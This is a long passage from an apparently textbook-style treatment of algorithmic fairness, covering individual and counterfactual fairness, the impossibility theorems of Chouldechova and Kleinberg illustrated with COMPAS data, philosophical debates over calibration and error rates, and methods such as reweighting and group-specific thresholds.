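All four measures compare groups as a whole, so a system can satisfy them and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different standard, individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people. Suppose that d(x, y) measures how different two loan applicants are, from 0 to 1, and that r(x) is the probability that the bank refuses applicant x. The bank is individually fair if, for every pair of applicants,

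|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If Ruth and a salaried applicant are 0.05 apart, their chances of refusal may differ by at most five percentage points. A fixed threshold usually breaks this rule, because it refuses someone with a score of 20.1% and accepts a very similar person with 19.9%. A bank could comply by using a lottery for borderline cases, with the odds of refusal increasing gradually with the score.

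The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of similarity. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that it has to be specific to the task and has to come from outside. The bank's records can show that Ruth's income varies more than a salaried customer's, but not how much that difference should count.

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares a person with an imagined version of the same person. A decision about Ruth is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had she been a man, allowing for everything else that would then have been different. If X stands for her features and G←b means "had the person belonged to group b", the condition is

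P(F<sub>G←a</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(F<sub>G←b</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = a)

This test requires more than changing "female" to "male" on the form. Suppose Ruth earns £2,000 a month but would have earned £2,200 as a man, because her customers pay women less. A model that uses her income may fail the test even without access to her sex. A model that first added £200 to her income could pass.

The test needs a causal model, which the data don't supply. Ruth's records would look the same if she earned £2,000 because she preferred shorter rounds and would have preferred them as a man too, in which case there would be nothing to correct. For a single person, there may be no way to tell which explanation is right.

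### Why equal predictive values produce unequal errors

In the 1970s, psychologists and statisticians showed that several definitions of a fair test could not all be met at once. After the COMPAS dispute, Chouldechova found a simple equation connecting the measures the two sides had relied on.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The group has p × N people with the outcome, and the system catches all of them except the share it misses. It also has (1 − p) × N people without the outcome, and the system wrongly flags some of those. The number of true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) is therefore

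TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N

FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N

The positive predictive value (PPV) is TP/(TP + FP), so the ratio of false to true positives is

FP/TP = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Substituting the first two lines into the third and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of having the outcome, depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

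Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the system has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| True positives | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

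In both groups, the system makes two false positives for every three true positives. Group A has more true positives, so it also has more false positives, and it has fewer people who will not reoffend. Someone in group A who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not reoffend.

The system could reduce group A's false positives from 200 to 50, lowering the group's false positive rate to 10%. If it still caught 300 of the 500 people with the outcome, its PPV for group A would rise to 86%, while group B's stayed at 60%. If it kept group A's PPV at 60% instead, it could catch only 75 of the 500, a false negative rate of 85%. Any two of the three measures can be equal across the groups, but the third will then differ because the groups' base rates differ.

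Chouldechova made the same calculation for COMPAS. To give Black defendants the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants, the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, instead of 28%.

The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS gap the base rates explain. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. That ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the tool catching a larger share of Black reoffenders (72% against 52% of white reoffenders), and 0.85 from its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants. So even with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been 63% higher for Black defendants.

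Unequal error rates matter most when a flag brings a penalty. If courts added a year to the sentence of everyone flagged, the average penalty for people who would not reoffend would be 78 days longer for Black defendants than for white ones. Among reoffenders, the gap would be 72 days. Chouldechova also found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

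### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, so the conflict doesn't depend on where anyone sets the threshold. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- the same average score, in both groups, among people who have the outcome;
- the same average score, in both groups, among people who don't.

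The last two conditions extend equalized odds to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, because a hundred people with scores of 30% will include 30 who have the outcome. Therefore, in each group,

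(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

By the other two conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone without the outcome must get a score of 0% and everyone with it a score of 100%, which is perfect prediction. Any two different base rates give the same solution. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions.

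The proof applies as much to a judge who writes down a probability for each defendant, or to a medical test for a disease that is more common in women than in men, as it does to software. It also doesn't assume prejudice or bad data. Even someone who knew the exact risk for every combination of features could not avoid the conflict.

When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but it may not be useful. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three but doesn't help a court distinguish between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that finding out whether a more informative score would also meet them is NP-complete if everyone with the same features must get the same score, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

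Statistical parity conflicts with the other measures too. A calibrated score has an average equal to the base rate, so two groups with different base rates can't have the same average score. Statistical parity is also hard to combine with equalized odds, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines how the two relate. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between the shares flagged is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, the gap is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points. With these base rates, the gap disappears only if the system flags people with and without the outcome equally often, and then the flags don't help predict the outcome.

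Kleinberg and colleagues wrongly say that the two can never hold together when base rates differ, because they overlook this useless case. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) includes it and proves that, when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: scores have the same distribution in both groups, scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and each score means the same thing in both groups.

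### What the proofs leave open

These results rule out exact equality on certain combinations of measures, but several less demanding goals remain possible. The results are often summarized as "fairness is impossible", which is much stronger than what they prove.

One is equality on a smaller set of measures. Statistical parity and equal predictive value are compatible for yes-or-no flags, even with unequal base rates. In the example above, the system could flag 200 people in each group and be right about 120 of them. Both groups would then have a PPV of 60%. But it would miss 76% of the people with the outcome in group A and 40% in group B. (Smola and Smola's result doesn't exclude this, because they require a low score to have the same meaning in both groups as well.)

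A system that flags people can have equal PPV, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups without predicting perfectly, even when the outcome is more common in one group. If it never makes a false positive, its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. It can then miss 40% of the people with the outcome in both groups, and all three measures are still equal. A system that cautious would be rare.

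The proofs also allow improvements for everyone. Suppose better data raised the PPV in both groups from 60% to 80% and lowered the false negative rate from 40% to 20%. The false positive rate would then fall from 40% to 20% in group A and from 10% to 5% in group B. Both groups would be better off on all three measures, and the gap between their false positive rates would halve.

Approximate equality is possible as well, within limits. Suppose that two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%. With a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both, the false positive rates would be 40% and 27%. A compromise would spread the difference across all the measures:

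| | Group with base rate 50% | Group with base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives, per 1,000 people | 275 | 240 |
| False positives, per 1,000 people | 175 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 35% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 45% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 57% |

This compromise leaves no gap larger than five percentage points, but the system now misses 25 more people in the first group and wrongly flags 20 more in the second.

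Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting their three conditions only if the groups' base rates are close or the prediction is nearly perfect. If each condition may be off by 1% of its value, the base rates must be within about 11 percentage points of each other, or the average score for people with the outcome must be at least 89%. With a tolerance of 5%, the base rates could differ by up to 32 points, or the average score could be as low as 68%. Meeting either requirement doesn't guarantee that an acceptable score exists.

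### How severe is the conflict in practice?

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have, with and without a tolerance for differences between the groups. They counted in steps of one percentage point. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations across all pairs of base rates, and only where the base rates were equal. With a tolerance of ten points, they found 199,314. A tolerance of five points left many combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. More combinations were possible when base rates were near 50%.

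They then looked at real data on exams in Ukraine, schools in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh, and work and travel in the United States. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected attribute or other characteristic, they checked whether any selection of people would keep all three measures close across groups without lowering the PPV, which they capped at 70%. Such a selection existed for all but three pairings. One of the three exceptions was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. A selection did exist for travel times in New York, even though base rates differed between racial groups by 21 percentage points.

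This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it may seem, because the computer had access to everyone's actual outcome when it selected people. A real model has to predict outcomes from features and may not be able to find the same people. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate problem.

For yes-or-no decisions, Smola and Smola prove a minimum for the sum of two gaps between groups: the gap in the share of people flagged, and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The minimum is the difference in base rates multiplied by how informative the flags are, measured as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For COMPAS, the base rates differ by 12 points, and the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 27 points for Black defendants and 29 for white defendants, so the minimum is about 3.5 points. The actual sum is 45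 points, so the difference in base rates makes only a small part of the disparity on these two measures unavoidable.

Removing most of the remaining disparity would require giving up something else. If white defendants had the same error rates as Black defendants, their PPV would fall to 51%, compared with 63% for Black defendants. If Black defendants had the white error rates instead, their PPV would be 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. Equal error rates would widen the PPV gap from 4 points to 11 or 12, and would normally require a different threshold for each race. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what fairness requires.

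The loss of information may be small. Smola and Smola tested the best possible decision rules on COMPAS and on two sets of income data, using ten random splits of each. In all 30 cases, equalizing the error rates made the rules less informative only for the group that was easier to predict.

Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a system is fair. If the two groups' features differ in any way, a system that passes the checklist will fail some further test, even when base rates are equal. However, the theorem counts any comparison of averages as a criterion, including many that nobody would care about, so it doesn't show that the remaining differences matter. In the COMPAS data, the differences left after satisfying the best two criteria were too small to measure.

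### Changing the base rates

All these proofs take the base rates as fixed. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) instead proposes adjusting the data to represent a fairer world and making predictions for that world. If the groups have equal base rates there, the conflict disappears. But a bank that lends according to the adjusted data will still see defaults at the actual rates, so it has to decide who should bear the cost of the difference.

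Adjusted data can also give a false impression of success. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The groups then appeared to have reached parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Base rates can also change because people respond to a system. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, analyse decisions such as tax audits, where people choose whether to comply partly based on what will happen if they are flagged. Their method first equalizes the error rates, then adjusts the consequences of a flag for each group until both groups comply equally often. Equal base rates and equal error rates make the predictive values equal too.

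However, the same flag may now mean a larger fine for one group than for another. Penn and Patty note that income-based fines and means-tested benefits already attach different consequences to the same decision, but many people would object to a fine that depended on race. The consequences can also be equal in some circumstances, but not in general. The method also works only if people can change the outcome, as a defendant may be able to do by not reoffending. It doesn't work for outcomes such as carrying a gene, which a patient can't change.

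Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the conflict seems inescapable because researchers study each decision in isolation. Green recommends reducing the social inequalities that make base rates differ, and reducing the harm that unfavourable decisions cause. The second approach doesn't remove the mathematical conflict, but it changes the consequences of errors. Suppose that a court used COMPAS to offer flagged defendants help with housing or addiction, instead of detaining them. A false positive would then be an unnecessary offer of help, while reoffenders whom the tool had not flagged would miss out. With the error rates in Broward County, 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders would miss out.

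## Which definition, if any, captures what fairness requires?

Given the impossibility results, we can either accept that every imperfect system is unfair in some respect or argue that some of the conflicting definitions aren't requirements of fairness. The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't tell us which definitions to drop because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. People can count as alike because they will not reoffend or because they have the same score.

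### Coins in two rooms

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that we should drop nearly all the proposed definitions of fairness. Hedden imagines an obviously fair system and checks which definitions it violates. If a fair system can violate a definition, fairness doesn't require meeting it.

Suppose 40 people each receive a coin at random. The coins are weighted, and each has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. Each person then enters room A or room B at random. A system predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other system could be expected to do better. It still makes mistakes, because a coin labelled 75% lands tails a quarter of the time.

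By chance, room A has 12 people with coins labelled 75% and 8 with coins labelled 12.5%. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 60% and 10 with coins labelled 40%. If the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions, the results are as follows, with heads as the positive outcome.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
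| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31% | 48% |

This system violates ten of the eleven definitions that Hedden considers. It satisfies only calibration within groups, since a score of 60% means a 60% chance of heads in either room. The system makes more mistakes in room B because coins close to 50% are harder to predict. Unequal base rates can't be the cause, because the two rooms have the same base rate. Hedden argues that the extra mistakes don't wrong anybody in room B, so none of the ten definitions is necessary for fairness.

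Hedden's conclusion applies to predictions, not to the decisions people base on them, and Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. The argument for calibration is brief: if a score of 70% corresponded to different probabilities in two groups, relying on it would seem to treat people differently because of their group. But calibration might not be enough, since fairness may also depend on how a system works internally.

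Fairness may even require using group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. We can then calibrate the scores within each room only by basing them on the room. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to groups, Hedden would drop the requirement of blindness.

### Are rooms like races?

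Race and sex affect people's opportunities, their behaviour and what the data record about them, whereas rooms have no history of oppression and being in one doesn't change a person's coin. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, considers why differences between groups defined by traits like race and sex matter more than differences between arbitrary groups.

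Hedden grants that rooms are different but replies that a single counterexample can show that a condition isn't necessary. The example also doesn't depend on coins. We could randomly assign real borrowers, some of them poor because of past injustice, to two rooms. A lender's error rates might differ between the rooms, but not because the lender was unfair to anyone for being in a particular room.

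Seth Lazar and Jake Stone offer a way around this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that our reasons to care about a model's unequal performance can depend on the facts of a particular society, so they needn't apply in every possible world. Similarly, a low speed limit may be necessary for safety outside a school even though it isn't on a road without pedestrians. Hedden's example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but they could still be unfair between Black and white defendants in Florida.

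Unlike people, the coins also come with correct labels. Ruth's bank has to estimate her risk from other customers' records, which may be wrong or leave out what matters about her. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden in which she and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of predictions call for different fairness constraints.

### What a calibrated score says about one person

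Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the one definition that Hedden keeps. Its defenders often say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to. But everyone belongs to many groups. Hu imagines a system that gives a score of 80% to people in eight groups of equal size, who turn out to have the outcome at these rates:

| People with a score of 80% | Men | Women |
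|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated for race and age, since the average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It isn't calibrated for sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her risk is 80% if we think of her as white, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we combine all three facts. Learning her occupation might change the figure again. Philosophers call the choice between these figures the reference class problem, and they have no agreed solution.

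Calibrating the score for more groups would help, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because we could always define a group of the people an imperfect one gets wrong. Hu adds that a general method for finding the right group for each person would make calibration unnecessary, because we could look up the rate for Emily's group and ignore her score.

A defender of calibration could claim only that white people with a score of 80% have the same average risk as Black people with that score. Hu thinks this is little comfort to Emily. Averages are still useful to a court, because a judge who discovers that the same score means an average risk of 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women has found a particular mistake and can correct it. Hu allows that calibration may have other justifications, such as helping to look for unfairness. But the objection means that we can't infer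 that each person is treated fairly from the fact that a score passes the test for race.

Failing the test may not prove unfairness either. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, describes an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. To decide whether it is unfair to men, we would want to know whether its mistakes raise or lower their grades.

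Hellman argues more broadly that equal predictive value concerns what we should believe, while fairness is mostly about what we do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, even on the same evidence, because a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful finding of liability.

### Base-rate tracking

Benjamin Eva proposes comparing average scores instead. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defines base-rate tracking as the requirement that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates:

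average score of a − average score of b = base rate of a − base rate of b

With base rates of 50% and 20%, the average scores must be 30 percentage points apart. A larger gap would exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a smaller gap would hide some of it. Eva considers both unfair. If women reoffended much less often than men but a court's system gave both groups similar scores, women would have grounds to complain.

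COMPAS would fail a version of this test applied to flags. In ProPublica's figures, the base rates for Black and white defendants differed by 12 percentage points, but the shares flagged differed by 24.

Base-rate tracking is less demanding than calibration. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove that every calibrated score satisfies base-rate tracking, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. A score that is 17 points too high for everyone also satisfies it, although that score isn't calibrated. But the conflict described in the previous section remains under this weaker test. Stewart, Eva and colleagues also prove that a score can satisfy both base-rate tracking and equalized odds only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and that comparing ratios instead of differences doesn't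 remove the conflict.

Averages can also conceal unfair treatment within a group. Hu discusses Eva's example of a system that gives drivers with good credit a 5% risk of an accident and drivers with bad credit a 10% risk. The true rates are 2.5% and 5% for older drivers, and 3.75% for younger drivers whatever their credit. If the four groups are the same size, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same accident rate, so the system passes a test that compares the age groups' averages. Eva thinks it is fair to both age groups. Hu disagrees, because the system doubles the scores of young drivers with bad credit even though credit has nothing to do with their risk, and it doesn't help them that the errors cancel out across their age group.

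Another difficulty is that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags are scanned although some passengers pose a greater risk than others. Many people would consider it less fair to search only the high-risk passengers. Eva could reply that scanning everyone isn't the same as giving everyone the same risk score. That would protect base-rate tracking as a rule for scores, but the rule would then give little guidance on how to treat the people scored.

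### The case for comparing errors

People who define fairness by error rates focus on those harmed by the mistakes. Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, because it can show how a system balances the two kinds of error. In ProPublica's data, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Suppose that juries convicted white defendants only when the evidence proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. This would obviously be discrimination, and the error ratios for the two groups would differ.

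However, a difference in ratios can have other causes, so Hellman treats it as a sign of unfairness and not as unfairness itself. For example, if the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court would free almost all of them without changing its standard of proof. Hellman thinks that when ratios are unequal, we should check the data more carefully, especially for groups that have suffered discrimination, and ask whether the system is carrying an earlier injustice forward.

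In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (2025), Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness depends on how much the decision maker cares about the plight of people from one group relative to people from another, not on the outcomes for each group. A judge who would accept two wrongful detentions of Black defendants to prevent one crime, but only one wrongful detention of a white defendant, cares less about Black defendants, who would have reason to resent this even if the judge never made a mistake. Babic and Johnson King also treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness, which further information could overturn.

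Equal concern for each group can require different thresholds. Robert Long, who argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, thinks we should give equal weight to the risks and harms of errors for each group. In the bank's calculation, the threshold was the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative, or £1,000/£5,000. Suppose that wrongly releasing someone causes 4 units of harm, wrongly detaining someone with savings causes 1, and wrongly detaining someone who would lose a home causes 2. With harm in place of money, the threshold for detention should be 1/5, or 20%, for the person with savings and 2/6, or 33%, for the other.

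A court that knew only the defendants' races might set different thresholds by race, because members of one group are more likely to lose their homes. But this would give a wealthy member of that group a higher threshold than a poor member of the other. The court would follow Long's reasoning more closely by asking about defendants' circumstances.

Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The face-analysis products that Buolamwini and Gebru tested were probably unfair by this standard, since the companies greatly reduced the errors for darker-skinned women within months. An advantage of this standard over strict equality is that it gives companies no reason to equalize error rates by deliberately misclassifying more white men.

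David Gray Grant describes a related problem, "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have more trouble showing it. Reliable borrowers in a poor neighbourhood may look the same to the bank as neighbours who will default. The reliable borrowers can therefore have a complaint about false positives even when every score is calibrated.

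### Same threshold, different error rates

The main objection to comparing error rates is that they depend on the mix of risks in each group, even if everyone faces the same threshold. Suppose a court detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 30%. Each defendant's risk is either 60% or 20%, and the court knows which. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants have the higher risk. In group B, 20 of 100 do.

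| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained (risk of 60%) | 50 | 20 |
| Released (risk of 20%) | 50 | 80 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Released, would reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 16/28 = 57% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to be in jail as those in group B, even though the court treats people with the same risk the same way. Ian Ayres called this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold determines only how people on either side of it are treated, but a group's error rate also depends on how many of its members are far from the threshold.

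The police could even lower group A's false positive rate by arresting more people. If they arrested another 100 members of group A, each with a 20% risk, the court would release them all, and the rate would fall from 33% to 14% without helping anyone already in jail.

To lower group A's rate to 11% without new arrests, the court could release about 33 of the 50 high-risk defendants. That would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group. About 20 of those released would reoffend, and since much violent crime takes place within racial groups, many of the victims might also belong to group A. In the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel similarly warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

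Goel also warns that calibration guarantees little. Suppose the court knows only each defendant's group, just as Ruth's bank once knew only who was a courier. The calibrated scores are 40% for everyone in group A and 28% for everyone in group B, so with the same 30% threshold the court will detain all of group A and none of group B. A court or company that wanted to discriminate could therefore discard useful information and still claim to use calibrated scores and the same threshold for everyone.

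The objection also assumes that the scores reflect people's true risks. If the police had detected a larger share of group A's offences, some people in group A with a score of 60% would really have a lower risk, and the common threshold would be stricter for that group. Unequal error rates can result from biased records or from a real difference in risks, so they aren't enough to tell which is the cause. But they do give a reason to investigate, which is all that Hellman claims.

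### When a flag brings jail and when it brings help

The same error rates can be unfair in one use and harmless in another. If the court jails everyone it flags, its mistakes do the most harm to members of group A who would not have reoffended. If it offers them help instead, as in the COMPAS example in the previous section, a false negative is the more serious mistake, and group B's false negative rate is more than twice group A's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars therefore refuse to judge an algorithm's fairness apart from its use.

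Hedden instead concludes that the unfairness may lie in the decision or in society, not in the prediction. A congestion charge costs poor drivers a larger share of their income, but the government could cut income tax for low earners instead of abandoning the charge or exempting poor drivers from it. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate prediction and change how it treats the people the prediction flags. Hedden accepts that the better remedy is sometimes politically impossible, and a company that sells risk scores can't change tax law. In some such cases, Hedden thinks there is good reason to modify or abandon a system that is itself fair.

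Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) argue in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects. This principle helps to explain why people disagree about the right measure for a given use. If detention is justified only for people who will in fact reoffend, then everyone who won't reoffend should have the same chance of avoiding it, which supports equal false positive rates. If a high risk on the available evidence is enough to justify detention, then people with the same risk should have the same chance of avoiding it, which supports a common threshold.

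The case for equal error rates is stronger when a system detects a need that people already have than when it predicts what they will do. If illness is what entitles a patient to extra nursing, then two equally ill patients should have the same chance of getting it, and a hospital that misses a larger share of its sick Black patients than of its other sick patients is treating them unfairly. A court deciding bail cannot know who will reoffend, so it can act only on evidence of risk.

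### The complaint of not being judged as an individual

All of these measures compare groups, but Ruth may object to being judged as a member of any group. She has never missed a payment, and she doesn't see why other couriers' defaults should count against her.

The bank could add her payment record to its model, but it would then be judging her as one of the couriers who have never missed a payment. However many facts it adds, it has to learn from other people what those facts predict. It would also run out of data, because three yes-or-no facts would divide its 50 couriers into eight groups of about six, too few for a reliable estimate. Human loan officers also generalize from past customers, so a demand to avoid generalizing altogether would rule out their judgements.

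A more modest demand is that the bank consider the right facts about Ruth. Some philosophers want decision makers to avoid generalizing about certain groups, such as races, and others want them to use more detailed information. Benjamin Eidelson argues that generalizing from race or sex can be fair if the decision maker also pays attention to how a person's own choices set her apart from the group. On this view, Ruth has a good complaint if the bank ignores her ten years of prompt payments, but not merely because it used statistics.

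Dwork's rule that similar people should receive similar treatment depends on a measure of similarity. Eva argues that if a second algorithm supplies that measure, we need to know whether that algorithm is fair, and checking it by the same rule would require a third algorithm. Equally accurate models may also differ on whom Ruth resembles. Eva concludes that group measures detect unfairness at least as well as Dwork's rule does.

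Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen point out that equality can also be a reason to ignore individual differences. Every adult citizen gets one vote, for example, no matter how well informed they are. A bank can't ignore differences between borrowers and stay in business, but a public service might have good reason to treat everyone the same.

### Can anyone isolate race or sex?

To compare groups, researchers have to decide what race or sex includes. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a high income and to nobody with a low one. If 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have a high income, those are also the two groups' approval rates. The gap disappears if we compare only people with the same income.

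Fabian Beigang favours this second kind of comparison, between matched people who are alike in everything relevant except race, and proposes applying both predictive parity and equalized odds to them. But matching on income assumes that income is separate from race. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann would question that assumption. They argued that in a society that steers boys towards mathematics, studying it is partly what makes someone male. Likewise, if having less access to well-paid work is part of being Black in the United States, then matching on income removes some of what the researchers set out to study.

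In its strong form, this view implies that a measure relying on a race label in the data can't show whether a system is fair to real racial groups. In a weaker form, it implies only that researchers must state and defend the idea of race they are using. *Proceed with Caution*, by Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach, similarly argues that judging which cases are alike requires attention to the social structures behind them. Two applicants with the same exam results may not be alike if one went to a much worse school.

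Naftali Weinberger proposes studying the signals that a decision maker receives, which avoids this dispute. The résumé audits take this approach and can show that a recruiter or a model responds to a Black-sounding name, whichever theory of race is correct.

This is a good defense of the audits, but it doesn't settle whether the bank should match applicants by income, because income is both a signal of race and evidence about repayment. The strong form of the objection also seems to rule out too much. Obermeyer and colleagues used recorded race to discover that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and the hospital needed to know that whether or not race can be separated from poverty or access to care. The weaker form is more convincing. A bank that reports no racial gap "after adjusting for income" should also report the unadjusted gap and explain why it thinks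 the difference is fair.

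## Can a biased system be repaired?

A developer who finds an unfair disparity in a system can change the data before training, the goal of the training, or the way scores become decisions afterwards. If the disparity comes from the label, the developer should replace the label first, as happened with the health-care algorithm. The other methods are mainly for cases where nobody has a better label. They all require some record of people's protected attributes, because a developer can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each.

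### Before, during and after training

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others, until the label no longer depends on the group. A record from group g with label y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. Suppose a city has files on 1,000 welfare applicants it investigated, 400 of them migrants. Investigators found errors in 240 of the migrants' files (60%) and 240 of the other applicants' files (40%).

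| | Files | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Files after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant, error | 240 | 19.2% | 24% | 0.80 | 192 |
| Migrant, no error | 160 | 20.8% | 16% | 1.30 | 208 |
| Other resident, error | 240 | 28.8% | 24% | 1.20 | 288 |
| Other resident, no error | 360 | 31.2% | 36% | 0.87 | 312 |

After weighting, 48% of each group has an error. The city needs to know who is a migrant when it trains the model, but not when it scores new applicants. The weights can correct a mistake or introduce one, depending on why the rates differed. If investigators were harsher on migrants, the weights undo some of that. If migrants really made more errors, perhaps because the forms were hard to follow in a second language, the model will learn to underestimate their risk. Equal rates in the training data also don't guarantee equal error rates once the city applies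 a threshold to the scores.

A developer can instead add a constraint during training. An ordinary training procedure looks for the model with the fewest errors. A constrained one might minimize

errors + λ × gap

where the gap is, say, the difference in false positive rates in percentage points, and λ is the number of extra errors the developer will accept to narrow it by one point. Suppose one model makes 100 errors per 1,000 people with a 12-point gap, and another makes 110 errors with a 2-point gap. The procedure will choose the second model if λ is greater than 1. The cost is lower accuracy, and a gap that is small in the training data may be larger among new applicants. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) treats bail in this way, maximizing public safety subject to a fairness constraint. It concludes that meeting the usual definitions can substantially reduce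 safety, while pursuing safety alone can produce stark racial disparities.

The third method leaves the model unchanged and sets a different threshold for each group. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. This works even on software that the court has bought and can't retrain. But the court has to know each defendant's race when it decides, and it will treat some defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

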